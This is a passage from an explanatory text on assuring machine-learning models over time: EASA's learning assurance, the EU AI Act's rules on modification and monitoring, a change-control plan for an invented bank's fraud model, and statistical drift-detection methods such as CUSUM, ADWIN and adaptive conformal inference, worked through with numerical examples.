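The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out its approach in a concept paper on machine learning. Aviation engineers normally assure software by tracing each piece of code back to a written requirement. This does not work for a model's parameters, because they come from data. EASA therefore adds "learning assurance", a set of planned actions to establish with adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The model must also meet its requirements and perform well enough on data it was not trained on.

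The definition suits a model that has finished learning. If a model kept changing its parameters in flight, it would still be learning, and nobody could have found the errors in the later steps of that process. A manufacturer probably could not show learning assurance for such a model without limiting in advance how far it may change.

EASA also restricts what a finished model can be used for. Engineers give aircraft software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA says it will at first limit models trained on labelled examples to level C or below, and models trained without labels to level D, because there are no accepted methods yet for meeting some of the hardest objectives.

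EASA's proposed third edition of the paper adds operations with no human user present and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Developers can complete reinforcement learning in a simulator before approval, so adding it would not by itself allow models that learn in service.

The concept paper is not law. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal was the first step in making the rules, and the public had three months to comment.

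### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that score people's creditworthiness or decide who is eligible for public benefits. The credit-scoring category exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, so the invented bank's lending model would be high-risk but its fraud model probably would not.

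The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling or using it, to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 43, the provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

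Article 43 makes an exception, much like the FDA's, for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to the model and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. So an online learner is lawful under that condition, but a provider that can only say "it will adapt to new data" would struggle to meet it.

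Article 15 also requires developers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which is the feedback loop described in the previous section. Article 10 sets a related duty for the data used to develop a system, and EASA included that duty in slides on how its aviation proposals correspond to the Act.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider follows a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and uses them to check that it still complies. Drift can make a frozen model perform badly without anyone changing it. Since this does not count as a modification, the provider has no duty to repeat the assessment, and only monitoring would reveal the problem.

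These high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act is weaker than the FDA's scheme in one respect, because providers do their own assessments for most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring. A bank that builds its own lending model would therefore decide for itself whether a change was substantial, subject to later checks by the authorities.

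### A change-control plan for the fraud model

The invented bank could write a short plan that follows the FDA's approach. "Rapid" payments are those from cards used several times in the past hour, as in the previous section.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Refit the same type of model, with the same features, at most once a month; move the threshold within a stated range |
| Changes that need a new approval | A new feature, data supplier or type of model; any use beyond card payments |
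| Test set | The latest 28 days of payments with known outcomes, none used in fitting, including a random 1% of would-be blocks that the bank let through, each counted as 100 |
| Acceptance limits | At least 75% of all frauds blocked and at most 1.5% of honest payments, after allowing for the margin of error; at least 95% of frauds among rapid payments |
| Rollback rule | Keep the previous version ready; return to it within an hour if daily blocks fall below 9,000 or exceed 14,000, and at once if outcomes put recall below 75% |

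The random 1% is the part a bank would be most tempted to drop, because it means knowingly letting some fraud through. Without it, the test set would contain only frauds that the current version missed, so almost any replacement would look better, including the one that stops blocking rapid payments.

The test lasts 28 days to collect enough frauds for a reliable result. The randomly released payments include about 16 frauds a day, or about 448 in four weeks. If a new version has a recall of 80% and catches nine in ten of the frauds that the current one blocks, the margin of error is between two and three percentage points, and the version passes. With one week of data, the margin would be nearly five points, so a good version could fail by chance.

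The plan also leaves the model less up to date. Outcomes take 45 days, so the test payments are between 45 and 72 days old, and the newest payment used in fitting is at least 73 days old. Once the model has passed, the bank might want to refit it on all the data, but that would produce a new, untested version.

Rollback deals with bad updates. It worked for Cloudflare because the fault was in the new file and engineers still had an old one. It does not help with drift or a broken pipeline, since the previous version would receive the same data. In the earlier example of a payment count stuck at zero, the daily blocks fell only to 10,980, so the rule would not have applied.

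### When the data change after approval

The main objection to approving a fixed version is that the approval can become worthless the next time the data shift. A certificate issued for the first Google Flu Trends model at its launch in 2008 would have been out of date by the following spring, even though the model had not changed. A bank or hospital that relies on such a certificate may even be worse off than one without it, if the certificate gives people a reason to stop checking the model.

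Defenders of the view reply that an approval can carry conditions of use and a review date. In aviation, the conditions in which a model is meant to work are called its operational design domain, and EASA wants developers to define one for each component that contains a model. A system that helps pilots to land by camera might be approved for daylight and certain kinds of runway. If a pilot tries to use it at night, the approval does not apply, and a simple check can switch the system off.

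The bank could approve the fraud model on the condition that the fraud rate doesn't fall below a minimum, calculated from the formula for precision. With 80% recall and 1% of honest payments blocked, precision stays above 10% only while at least 0.14% of payments are fraudulent. But the bank learns the fraud rate 45 days late, so it could breach the condition for weeks without knowing. Conditions on the inputs, such as the share of payments from abroad, are quicker to check but miss concept drift.

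A review date limits how long an unnoticed shift can last. Suppose a fraud model's recall falls from 80% to 60% at a random time, which lets through 400 extra frauds a day. If the bank checks recall only once a year, the next check will be six months away on average, and 73,000 extra frauds will go through before then. With quarterly reviews the figure is about 18,000. The outcome delay adds to both totals. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, certificates from outside assessors can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, which is far too long for a fraud model to go without review. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, argues against fixed-term certificates altogether, as discussed under continuous assurance.

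The right interval depends on how fast the model gets worse, and a later section covers the evidence on that. The approval should also specify what happens when a condition fails or the date passes. If the bank has nothing else ready, it must either run an unapproved model or let a million payments a day through almost unchecked. It could avoid that choice by approving a simpler fallback model alongside the main one.

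## The case for statistical monitoring

Supporters of statistical monitoring want operators to notice a change soon after it happens rather than wait for a review date. Nobody approving Google Flu Trends in 2008 could have predicted how a new virus would alter people's searches, and a bank can't list the tactics that thieves will invent next year. Supporters argue that if nobody can foresee what will change, assurance has to depend on evidence that the operator will notice the change soon enough.

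Three delays determine how much harm a change does before it ends:

extra harm = extra harm per day × (days until outcomes arrive + days until an alarm + days until a fix)

In the earlier example of recall falling from 80% to 60%, a bank that checks the model yearly lets through about 91,000 extra frauds on average, including those during the outcome delay. If it instead checks daily, notices the drop on the first day of bad outcomes and takes two days to fix the model, it lets through 19,200, nearly all of them during the outcome delay.

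Operators monitor both inputs and errors. A check on errors detects harm, but only once outcomes are known. Inputs are available immediately, so a check on them can raise an alarm the same day, though the change it detects may be harmless.

### Pipeline checks

The simplest monitors test whether the data are usable at all. The bank could run these on every payment or every few minutes:

| Check | Example rule | Fault it would catch |
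|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every message has all the expected fields, and the amount is a number | A software update that renames a field |
| Range | The amount is above zero and below $1 million | A negative price |
| Freshness | The newest payment in the stored history is less than ten minutes old | A delayed stream of events |
| Missing values | Fewer than 1% of customer records lack an age | A join that fails to match records |
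| Share of zeros | Between 85% and 95% of hourly payment counts are zero | A count stuck at zero |

Software can write some of these rules. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) cites TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source tool that learns a schema from past data, computes statistics on new data and flags anomalies.

A check's position in the pipeline affects what it can detect. If the pipeline replaces every missing age with 33 and the bank counts missing ages afterwards, the count is always zero, so the bank has to count them before the replacement.

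The rule on zeros would have caught the earlier fault in which every card's hourly payment count became zero. If 90% of counts are normally zero, 200 zeros in a row would almost never occur by chance, and 200 payments arrive in about 17 seconds. The bank would miss a handful of frauds instead of 600 a day.

These checks need few resources, give few false alarms, and work best on faults that someone has anticipated. They would miss a change in what a value means, such as the one caused by the more sensitive troponin test.

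### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Pipeline checks can miss a gradual or subtle change in the inputs. Two-sample tests can be used to check for such a change by comparing recent inputs with a reference sample, usually from the training data or an earlier period when the system worked well.

#### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numerical feature at a time. For any value v, let F_old(v) be the share of old cases at or below v and F_new(v) the share of new ones. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

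D = largest value of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)| over all v

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and new data using D, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 60% of old payments were for $50 or less but only 52% of new ones are, D is at least 0.08. The test raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold that two samples from the same distribution would exceed only 5% of the time. With n cases in each sample, the threshold is about 1.36 × √(2/n).

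| Cases on each side | 5% threshold for D |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 |

With a million payments on each side, a gap of about 0.002 is enough to trigger an alarm. Suppose a chain of coffee shops accounts for 0.5% of the bank's payments and raises its usual price from $4.90 to $5.10. The share of payments at or below $5 falls by 0.005, more than twice the threshold, so the bank gets an alarm. The test has worked correctly, because the distribution did change, but it doesn't measure whether the change matters for the model.

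Small samples can make shifts in the data harder to detect. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. They then compared features of the old and new images in windows of 16, 32 and 64 images, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and several others. Detection generally improved as the windows grew, though one test did well even with 16 images. Larger windows also take longer to fill, which matters when a drone is searching for survivors.

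Methods that judge each image separately avoid the wait, but they scored a random new photograph as more unusual than a random old one only 71% to 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The detection rates for windows count only windows of changed images, so they don't show how often the tests would raise false alarms on unchanged images.

#### The population stability index

Banks have long used a measure that does not become stricter as samples grow. The population stability index sorts a feature's values into bins. If p is a bin's old share of cases and q its new share, then

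index = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed. By custom, analysts ignore a value below 0.1 and treat one above 0.25 as a large change.

Suppose the bank sorts payments by amount, and the shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%:

| Bin | Old share p | New share q | (q − p) × ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
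| Medium payments | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Large payments | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The index is 0.063, below the usual alarm level, even though the share of large payments grew by half. On a million payments a day, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would measure a gap of at least 0.1, about fifty times its threshold.

Whether the bank should care about the shift depends on how the fraud rate for large payments compares with the rate for others. If 0.6% of large payments and 0.1% of the others are fraudulent, the number of frauds rises from 2,000 to 2,500 a day. A model that still blocks 80% of frauds in each bin misses 500 a day instead of 400. The index would be the same if the fraud rates were equal, because it is calculated only from the share of payments in each bin.

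The 0.1 level can also be too strict. If a small hospital compares two weeks of 100 patients each, using ten bins, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. The same index is therefore much weaker evidence of a change at a small hospital than at a large bank, which has far more records.

#### A classifier that separates old from new

Both of these methods usually look at one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. In an extreme case, half of all payments are large, and these all move from day to night while the small ones all move from night to day, so neither feature's distribution changes.

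To detect this, the operator can mix equal numbers of old and new cases, label each one "old" or "new", train a second classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and it gets about 50% right. With 10,000 test cases, an accuracy above 50.8% would occur by chance only 5% of the time. In the day-and-night example, a classifier that uses both features would reach 100%.

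The features that the classifier uses to tell old data from new also help to locate the change. But any feature that grows with time, such as a transaction number, lets the classifier separate the two perfectly even when nothing relevant has changed, so the operator has to remove such features first.

None of these comparisons can detect pure concept drift. If thieves start making payments that look exactly like honest ones used to, and the overall mix stays the same, the inputs contain no sign of the change. A later section covers methods that estimate errors before outcomes arrive.

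### How false alarms multiply

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on one day in twenty. A fraud model may have 200 features, and testing each of them daily at that level produces an average of ten false alarms a day even when nothing has changed. If each takes an hour to check, the false alarms take up more than one full-time job. If one harmful change happens each month, the analyst has to find it among about 300 false alarms, and so has good reason to stop checking.

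The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. If the bank runs 200 tests at 0.025% each, the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%, so false alarms should come at least twenty days apart on average.

But the correction reduces only the alarms caused by chance. With a million payments in each sample, it raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold from 0.0019 to about 0.0030, and the shift caused by the coffee chain's price rise still exceeds that. To avoid alarms about real but trivial changes, the bank has to state how large a change it cares about.

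### Accumulating evidence over time

A test that starts over each day also wastes the information from earlier days. Ten days that are each slightly worse than usual are strong evidence of a problem, even if no single day would raise an alarm.

#### CUSUM

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up the daily departures from normal. The operator first converts each day's figure into z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its usual average. The running total S starts at zero and changes each day by this rule:

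new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

The allowance, k, is subtracted every day so that ordinary variation does not build up. The operator raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Suppose a bank tracks the share of frauds that its model misses. The daily share averages 20%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The average then rises by one standard deviation, to 22%.

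| Day after the rise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

No single day is as much as two standard deviations above normal, yet S passes 5 on the tenth day. That is typical, because S grows by an average of 0.5 a day after a rise of this size. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever one day is three standard deviations above normal, would take 44 days on average to catch the same rise. It would also give slightly more false alarms, about one every 740 days compared with one every 940 for CUSUM. (These averages assume that the days are independent and follow a bell curve.)

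The bank learns each day's figure 45 days later, so the alarm comes 55 days after the rise, by which time about 2,200 extra frauds have gone through. For a sudden fall in recall to 60%, CUSUM needs only one day of outcomes, because z is about 10. A faster statistical test would gain the bank almost nothing in that case, but getting some outcomes sooner, for example by phoning a sample of cardholders, could prevent thousands of frauds.

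CUSUM also works on figures that are available immediately, such as the number of blocked payments. When the payment count got stuck at zero, daily blocks fell by 600. If blocks normally vary by that much from day to day, a CUSUM set to detect falls would catch this one in about ten days, which is far slower than the pipeline check on zeros.

#### ADWIN

CUSUM requires the operator to know what is normal. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) instead estimates what is normal from a window of recent results, and adjusts the window's length automatically.

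After each new result, ADWIN considers different ways to split the window into an older and a newer part, and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, it concludes that something has changed and discards the older data. Otherwise the window keeps growing. For results between 0 and 1, the original threshold is

threshold = √( (1/(2m)) × ln(4n/δ) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

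Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of results in the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the permitted false-alarm probability.

Suppose δ is 5% and the bank's window holds the results for 40,000 frauds from 20 ordinary days and 2,000 from the latest day. The threshold is then about 6.3 percentage points. If the model's miss rate jumps from 20% to 40%, ADWIN detects the change with one day of outcomes and soon drops the old data. A rise to 22% takes longer to detect because, even with 40 ordinary days in the window, the threshold falls below 2 percentage points only after about 13 days of new outcomes.

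With ADWIN, nobody has to choose a window length in advance. This is useful because a long window gives precise averages while performance is stable, but a short one gives an up-to-date average after a change. However, once ADWIN has discarded the older data, the worse performance becomes the new baseline, so if the bank ignores the first alarm, it may not get another. An operator that has promised a particular error rate therefore also needs a monitor with a fixed standard.

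### Testing for harm directly

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) argue that an operator should ignore changes that leave a model's performance roughly intact, and that an alarm should mean the model has become worse by more than a stated amount. They designed a test to this standard.

The operator first chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The test works for any loss with a fixed maximum. The model's risk, R, is its average loss. Let R_S be the risk on the source, the population that supplied the test data before deployment, and R_T the risk on the target, the cases that the model meets in use. The operator also chooses a tolerance, ε. The two hypotheses are

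no harmful drift: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

harmful drift: R_T > R_S + ε

The operator knows neither risk exactly, so the test uses cautious estimates of both. U_S is an upper confidence bound on the source risk, calculated once from the held-out test. L_T(t) is a lower confidence bound on the target risk, recalculated as each outcome arrives, where t is the number of outcomes so far. The operator raises an alarm when

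L_T(t) > U_S + ε

The alarm sounds only when even a favourable estimate of current performance is worse than an unfavourable estimate of past performance by more than the tolerance.

For the invented bank, the risk is the share of frauds the model misses. In a held-out test with 2,000 frauds, the model missed 20% of them. A standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) adds three percentage points for uncertainty, so U_S is 23%. With a tolerance of five points, the bank raises an alarm when L_T(t) exceeds 28%.

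As a result, the alarm could miss a breach of the bank's claim to block at least 75% of frauds. If recall settled at 73%, the model would miss 27% of frauds, but the alarm would probably never sound. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version with an absolute limit, which suits the claim better. The bank would raise an alarm as soon as L_T(t) exceeded 25%, regardless of the original test result.

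#### Why constant checking is safe

An ordinary 95% confidence bound has a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size chosen in advance. An operator who recalculates it after every outcome gives it many chances to be wrong, and a single error is enough for a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this with simulated sequences of up to 1,000 outcomes and an ordinary bound designed to fail 10% of the time. The bound failed about as often as designed when they checked it once per sequence, but when they kept checking, the share of sequences in which it had failed at least once soon passed 10%.

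An operator can monitor a fraud model with a lower bound on its miss rate that has a limited chance of ever being wrong. One way to construct this bound is to simulate a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether the model will miss each fraud, at odds that would be fair if the true miss rate were 25%. Because nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, a gambler facing a true rate of 25% has at most a one in 40 chance of ever reaching $40, no matter how long the game lasts or how often anyone looks. If the gambler does reach $40, the operator can reject 25% with at most a 2.5% risk of error. The operator tests other miss rates the same way, and the lower bound is the smallest rate not yet rejected.

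U_S has a 2.5% chance of being too low, and L_T(t) has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high. If there is no harmful drift, a false alarm requires at least one of these errors, so the probability of a false alarm over the model's whole life is at most their sum, 5%.

An operator could also make ordinary bounds safe by dividing the permitted error among all future checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this produced much looser bounds, so the operator would detect harm later. Dividing the error this way does not account for the overlap between successive checks, which share nearly all their data.

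#### The experiments

In the first experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated cases from two overlapping classes. The second class made up 25% of the source data, and they used the best possible classifier for that mix. They set the tolerance at five percentage points, then varied the second class's share from 10% to 90%.

A test for any change in the share would mislead, because some changes reduce the classifier's errors. The formula for its error gives a rate of 12.7% at the original 25% share and 8.7% if the share falls to 10%. Errors exceed the tolerance only when the share rises above about 44%, and they reach 30% when it is 90%.

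The test was run 250 times on each mix, with 2,000 new cases drawn each time. It detected severe changes more often and with fewer cases than mild ones, and bounds that accounted for how much the losses varied worked better than the simple Hoeffding bound. With 1,000 source cases, the uncertainty in U_S was still about 2.5 points. By the same formula, that puts the alarm level at a share of around 53%, so the test would usually miss the mildly harmful mixes between 44% and 53%.

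In a further simulation, the mix drifted from 25% to 85% in steps of ten points every 200 cases. The gambling argument above assumes a constant error rate, so this simulation used a different bound, on the average risk since monitoring began. Monitoring with this bound consistently detected the rise in risk.

They then tested two image classifiers. They trained the first, a small neural network, on clean handwritten digits and then gave it digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. With a tolerance of ten points, only the shift was consistently harmful. A person would find the shifted digits the easiest to read, so an inspector judging by eye would have worried about the wrong change. The second model produced a set of possible labels for each photograph, built to include the right one 90% of the time. They added three levels of fog to the photographs, and only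 the thickest was consistently harmful.

A comparison method, which tests whether the data still behave like independent draws from one distribution, reacted similarly to a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. It did not detect a harmful change that was present from the first case, because the distribution stayed the same throughout.

#### What the test needs in practice

These experiments show that the test can separate harmful from harmless drift when outcomes are available. They don't show how well it works in a bank or hospital, because the data were simulated or artificially corrupted and every outcome was known. The test can use outcomes that arrive late, but the alarm is then delayed by the same amount. The bank would also need outcomes for blocked payments, such as those it releases at random, to estimate the share of frauds missed.

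Average risk since launch can also hide a recent decline in performance. Suppose a model misses 20% of frauds for a year and then starts missing 40%. The average since launch takes about four months to pass 25%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at each time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. This detects recent changes faster but gives a weaker guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. A bank that starts one test a day and wants to guarantee an average of at least 1,000 days to a false alarm must set δ to 0.1% rather than 5%.

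### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm reduces harm only if someone acts on it. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners. Their responses to drift and falling accuracy included retraining, restoring an earlier version, adjusting the pipeline and checking data quality. The right response depends on the cause, so the bank should investigate before it changes the model.

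| What investigators find | Response | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A broken data feed | Switch to a fallback and repair the feed | Retraining on the faulty data |
| Errors that began with a new release | Restore the previous version | Waiting 45 days for outcomes |
| Different customers but no more errors | Record the change and update the reference sample | Retraining only because the inputs moved |
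| More errors, with working data feeds | Send more cases to staff, then retrain and test the model under the change-control plan | Releasing the new model untested |

Some of the practitioners had set drift alarms to start retraining automatically. That saves time when customers have really changed, but it can turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. If the bank retrained on payments whose hourly count was stuck at zero, the new model would learn to ignore the count, and repairing the feed would not restore the model's recall.

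The bank should decide in advance who receives each alarm, how quickly they must respond and whether they may switch the model off. The University of Michigan's hospital, for example, switched off its sepsis alerts.

In the survey, 16% of practitioners said that identifying and fixing a problem took less than a day, 44% said one to two days, and about 40% said three days to more than a week. At 400 extra frauds a day, the bank would have 2,800 extra frauds in a week. The survey times are practitioners' own estimates, and presumably leave out problems that nobody noticed.

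### What practitioners monitor

Hira Naveed and several of the same colleagues wrote the survey and two reviews of the literature, so much of the evidence on practice comes from one group. The earlier review covers 136 studies of systems other than large language models. Model performance and data drift were among the most commonly monitored properties. For data drift, 19 studies used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and nine used the population stability index, but only one used a cumulative sum (CUSUM). The search excluded papers that only presented a new detection method, so the review probably undercounts CUSUM. Even so, the gap suggests that many teams compare snapshots when they could accumulate evidence over time.

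Nearly half of the 136 studies describe monitoring that is quick because it needs no outcomes, but most of these methods can show only that something has changed. Only one study monitored business value, the measure that might show whether a change mattered to the organisation.

The 2026 review includes generative AI and draws on 94 sources, 39 of them websites for monitoring tools. Naveed and colleagues divide a live system into five layers, from data preparation to the business process that uses the result. No source covered monitoring for all five, and only eight covered four. An alarm in one layer often has its cause in another. For example, a failed join can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Teams that monitor only some layers may therefore notice a problem without being able to find its cause.

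The survey suggests that monitoring is common but not universal. Of the respondents, 77% said they monitor their systems and 47% said they use automated methods. Naveed and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 188 practitioners that found most models in production had no monitoring. Both findings can be true, because someone who monitors only one model out of five still counts as monitoring. The 91 respondents are also not a representative sample. The researchers recruited most of them through LinkedIn, 35% lived in Pakistan, and more had experience in education than in any other field.

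About three-quarters of people who monitored their systems reported problems in operation, compared with about half of those who did not. Monitoring may reveal problems that teams without it miss, or teams may start monitoring after something goes wrong.

There is much less evidence that monitoring works than that people use it. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a method or tool. Of these, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live use. Most of the unevaluated claims come from companies that sell or distribute the tools. In the earlier review, about 13% of studies involved an evaluation in industry. An assurance case that relies on a monitor therefore needs its own evidence about that monitor, although these figures don't show that monitoring fails. The bank could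 collect some of this evidence by inserting known faults, such as a stuck count, into a copy of its data and recording how long each alarm takes.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms start to ignore the real ones too. The nurses at Michigan had this problem with sepsis alerts, and teams that monitor models can have it too. In the survey, Naveed and colleagues asked practitioners what made monitoring difficult, and about a third answered. The most common complaint was the extra work, including alert fatigue from false alarms, and many also had trouble setting thresholds. One respondent described "noisy alerts" and dashboards that could become overwhelming. Few complained about missing outcomes, which is surprising given how much difficulty they cause in fraud detection, but the respondents came from many fields.

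Researchers have paid little attention to alert fatigue. Only one of the 136 studies in the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues aimed to prevent it. The survey records that practitioners complain about alert fatigue, but it doesn't measure how many alarms they receive, how many are false, or how often they miss a real problem as a result.

Automation may make the imbalance worse. According to the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, software does most of the detection and sends the alerts, while people still do most of the investigation. A team can therefore add many more tests quickly without adding anyone to examine the results.

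A bank could start from the number of alarms its staff can investigate. If they have time for two false alarms a week and the bank runs 200 tests a day, each test can raise a false alarm at most once in 700 days, a rate of about 0.14% instead of 5%. The bank could also use CUSUM for all 200 features. With the limit h at 5, it would get a false alarm about every five days, compared with ten every day from separate tests at the 5% level. Raising h to 8 would cut this to about one every three months, but a rise of one standard deviation would then take about 16 days to detect instead of ten.

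## The case for continuous updating and continuous assurance

An alarm that a model has got worse is of limited use if the operator has nothing better to replace it with. Supporters of continuous updating expect both the world and the model to keep changing, so they would have an independent reviewer approve the process of change instead of a single version. That process includes how the operator collects data, refits the model, and tests, releases and withdraws new versions. The operator would also keep the assurance case current, so that it always covers the version making decisions. The FDA does something like this when it approves a rule for devices that update themselves.

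### How a new version goes into use

The simplest process is to retrain on a schedule. Under the invented bank's change-control plan, the newest payment used in fitting is at least 73 days old when a version goes into use. If the bank refits monthly, that payment is about 103 days old by the time the next version arrives. If it refits weekly, the payment is 80 days old. Retraining four times as often reduces that age by only about three weeks, because the outcome delay and the test period stay the same.

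Retraining after an alarm saves the bank from testing and releasing versions it doesn't need. But the alarm comes when the bank has the least data about the change. Suppose thieves switch a quarter of their frauds to a new tactic. On the first day that disputes reveal it, the bank has 500 examples of the new tactic and about 730,000 older frauds from the past year. A model fitted to all of them would hardly change, so the bank has to give recent cases extra weight or wait for more examples.

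An online learning model updates with each outcome, so nobody can test every version before use. Its operator can instead limit how much the parameters change in a day and run a copy against a fixed set of test cases every night.

#### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new version scores live payments while the old one still makes the decisions. The bank finds out within hours whether the new version crashes, runs too slowly or would block far more payments than the old one. It can also learn something about accuracy before the disputes arrive, by having investigators check the payments on which the two versions disagree. If there are 3,000 of these a day, investigators can check them all in 150 hours, a day's work for about 19 people.

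Shadow running cannot show how people would react to the new version, because the old version still makes the decisions that thieves encounter and adapt to.

#### Staged release and rollback

The bank can then let the new version decide a random 1% of payments, then 10%, then all of them. At the 1% stage, it handles 10,000 payments a day and should block about 116. If it wrongly blocks 2% of honest payments instead of 1%, it will block about 216. That is far outside the normal variation of about 21 either way, so the bank will notice on the first day.

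A drop in recall is harder to notice. At the 1% stage there are only 20 frauds a day, so a fall from 80% to 60% lets through four more a day, and daily blocks fall from 116 to 112. The bank learns of this only after 45 days. By then 180 extra frauds have gone through, compared with 18,000 if it had released the version to everyone at once. The drawback is that most customers also wait 45 days to benefit from a better version.

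Rollback is more complicated for a model that keeps learning. The bank has to restore a copy saved before the fault and leave out the bad data when it replays later outcomes. Otherwise the restored model learns the same fault again.

### Adaptive conformal inference

All of these procedures still produce evidence one version at a time. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a method with a mathematical guarantee about the updating rule itself. The guarantee holds however the data change and however often the operator retrains the model.

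#### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a set of values intended to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. Suppose a grid operator's model forecasts that demand in an hour will be 30,000 megawatts. The operator takes 999 earlier forecasts not used to fit the model, sorts them by the size of their error, and finds that the 900th smallest error is 1,200 megawatts. The prediction set then runs from 28,800 to 31,200 megawatts.

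This method is called conformal inference. It works if the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th smallest old error. This holds however bad the model is, but a worse model has larger errors and therefore wider sets.

The assumption fails when the data drift. In a heatwave, errors may exceed 1,200 megawatts for days, and the prediction sets will then miss the true value far more than 10% of the time.

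#### The update

Let α be the target error rate, here 0.1, and α(t) the working rate for case t. The operator builds each set from the past error that a share 1 − α(t) of cases did not exceed. When the outcome arrives, err(t) is 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not. The working rate then changes:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

The step size, γ, controls how fast the method reacts. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and widens the next set, while each success raises the rate by 0.001 and narrows the next set. Three misses in a row take the rate from 0.1 to 0.073, so the operator uses the 927th smallest error instead of the 900th. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the working rate stays steady only if about one set in ten misses.

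#### The long-run error bound

The working rate α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because no step is larger than γ and the rate moves back whenever it leaves the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set includes every possible value, so it cannot miss, and the rate rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss, and the rate falls.

Adding up the updates over T cases and rearranging gives

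average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

Since α(T+1) cannot leave its range, the average error differs from the target by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

For α = α(1) = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and 10,000 cases, the bound is (0.9 + 0.01) / (0.01 × 10,000) = 0.0091, so the average error is within 0.91 percentage points of 10%.

The limit is even tighter on excess misses, the harmful kind of error. The working rate can fall by only 0.11, from 0.1 to −0.01, but can rise by 0.91. Out of 10,000 sets, between 909 and 1,011 miss, which is at most 11 more than intended.

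#### Tests on real data

Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a 90% target and γ = 0.005. They compared it with an otherwise identical method that kept α(t) fixed. Both used a model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days, so the test compares ways of setting the uncertainty and doesn't cover frozen models. Measured over two-year windows, the adaptive sets stayed near 90% for all 12 stocks. The fixed method clearly failed on four, including Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis.

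They also predicted the 2020 votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 American counties, which they arranged by time zone to imitate the order of results on election night. The fixed method's success rate dropped at each change of time zone, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%.

The success rate swung much further from 90% when the stock model's errors were measured in absolute terms instead of relative to the forecast, even though the long-run guarantee was the same.

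### Bad weeks, badly served groups and late outcomes

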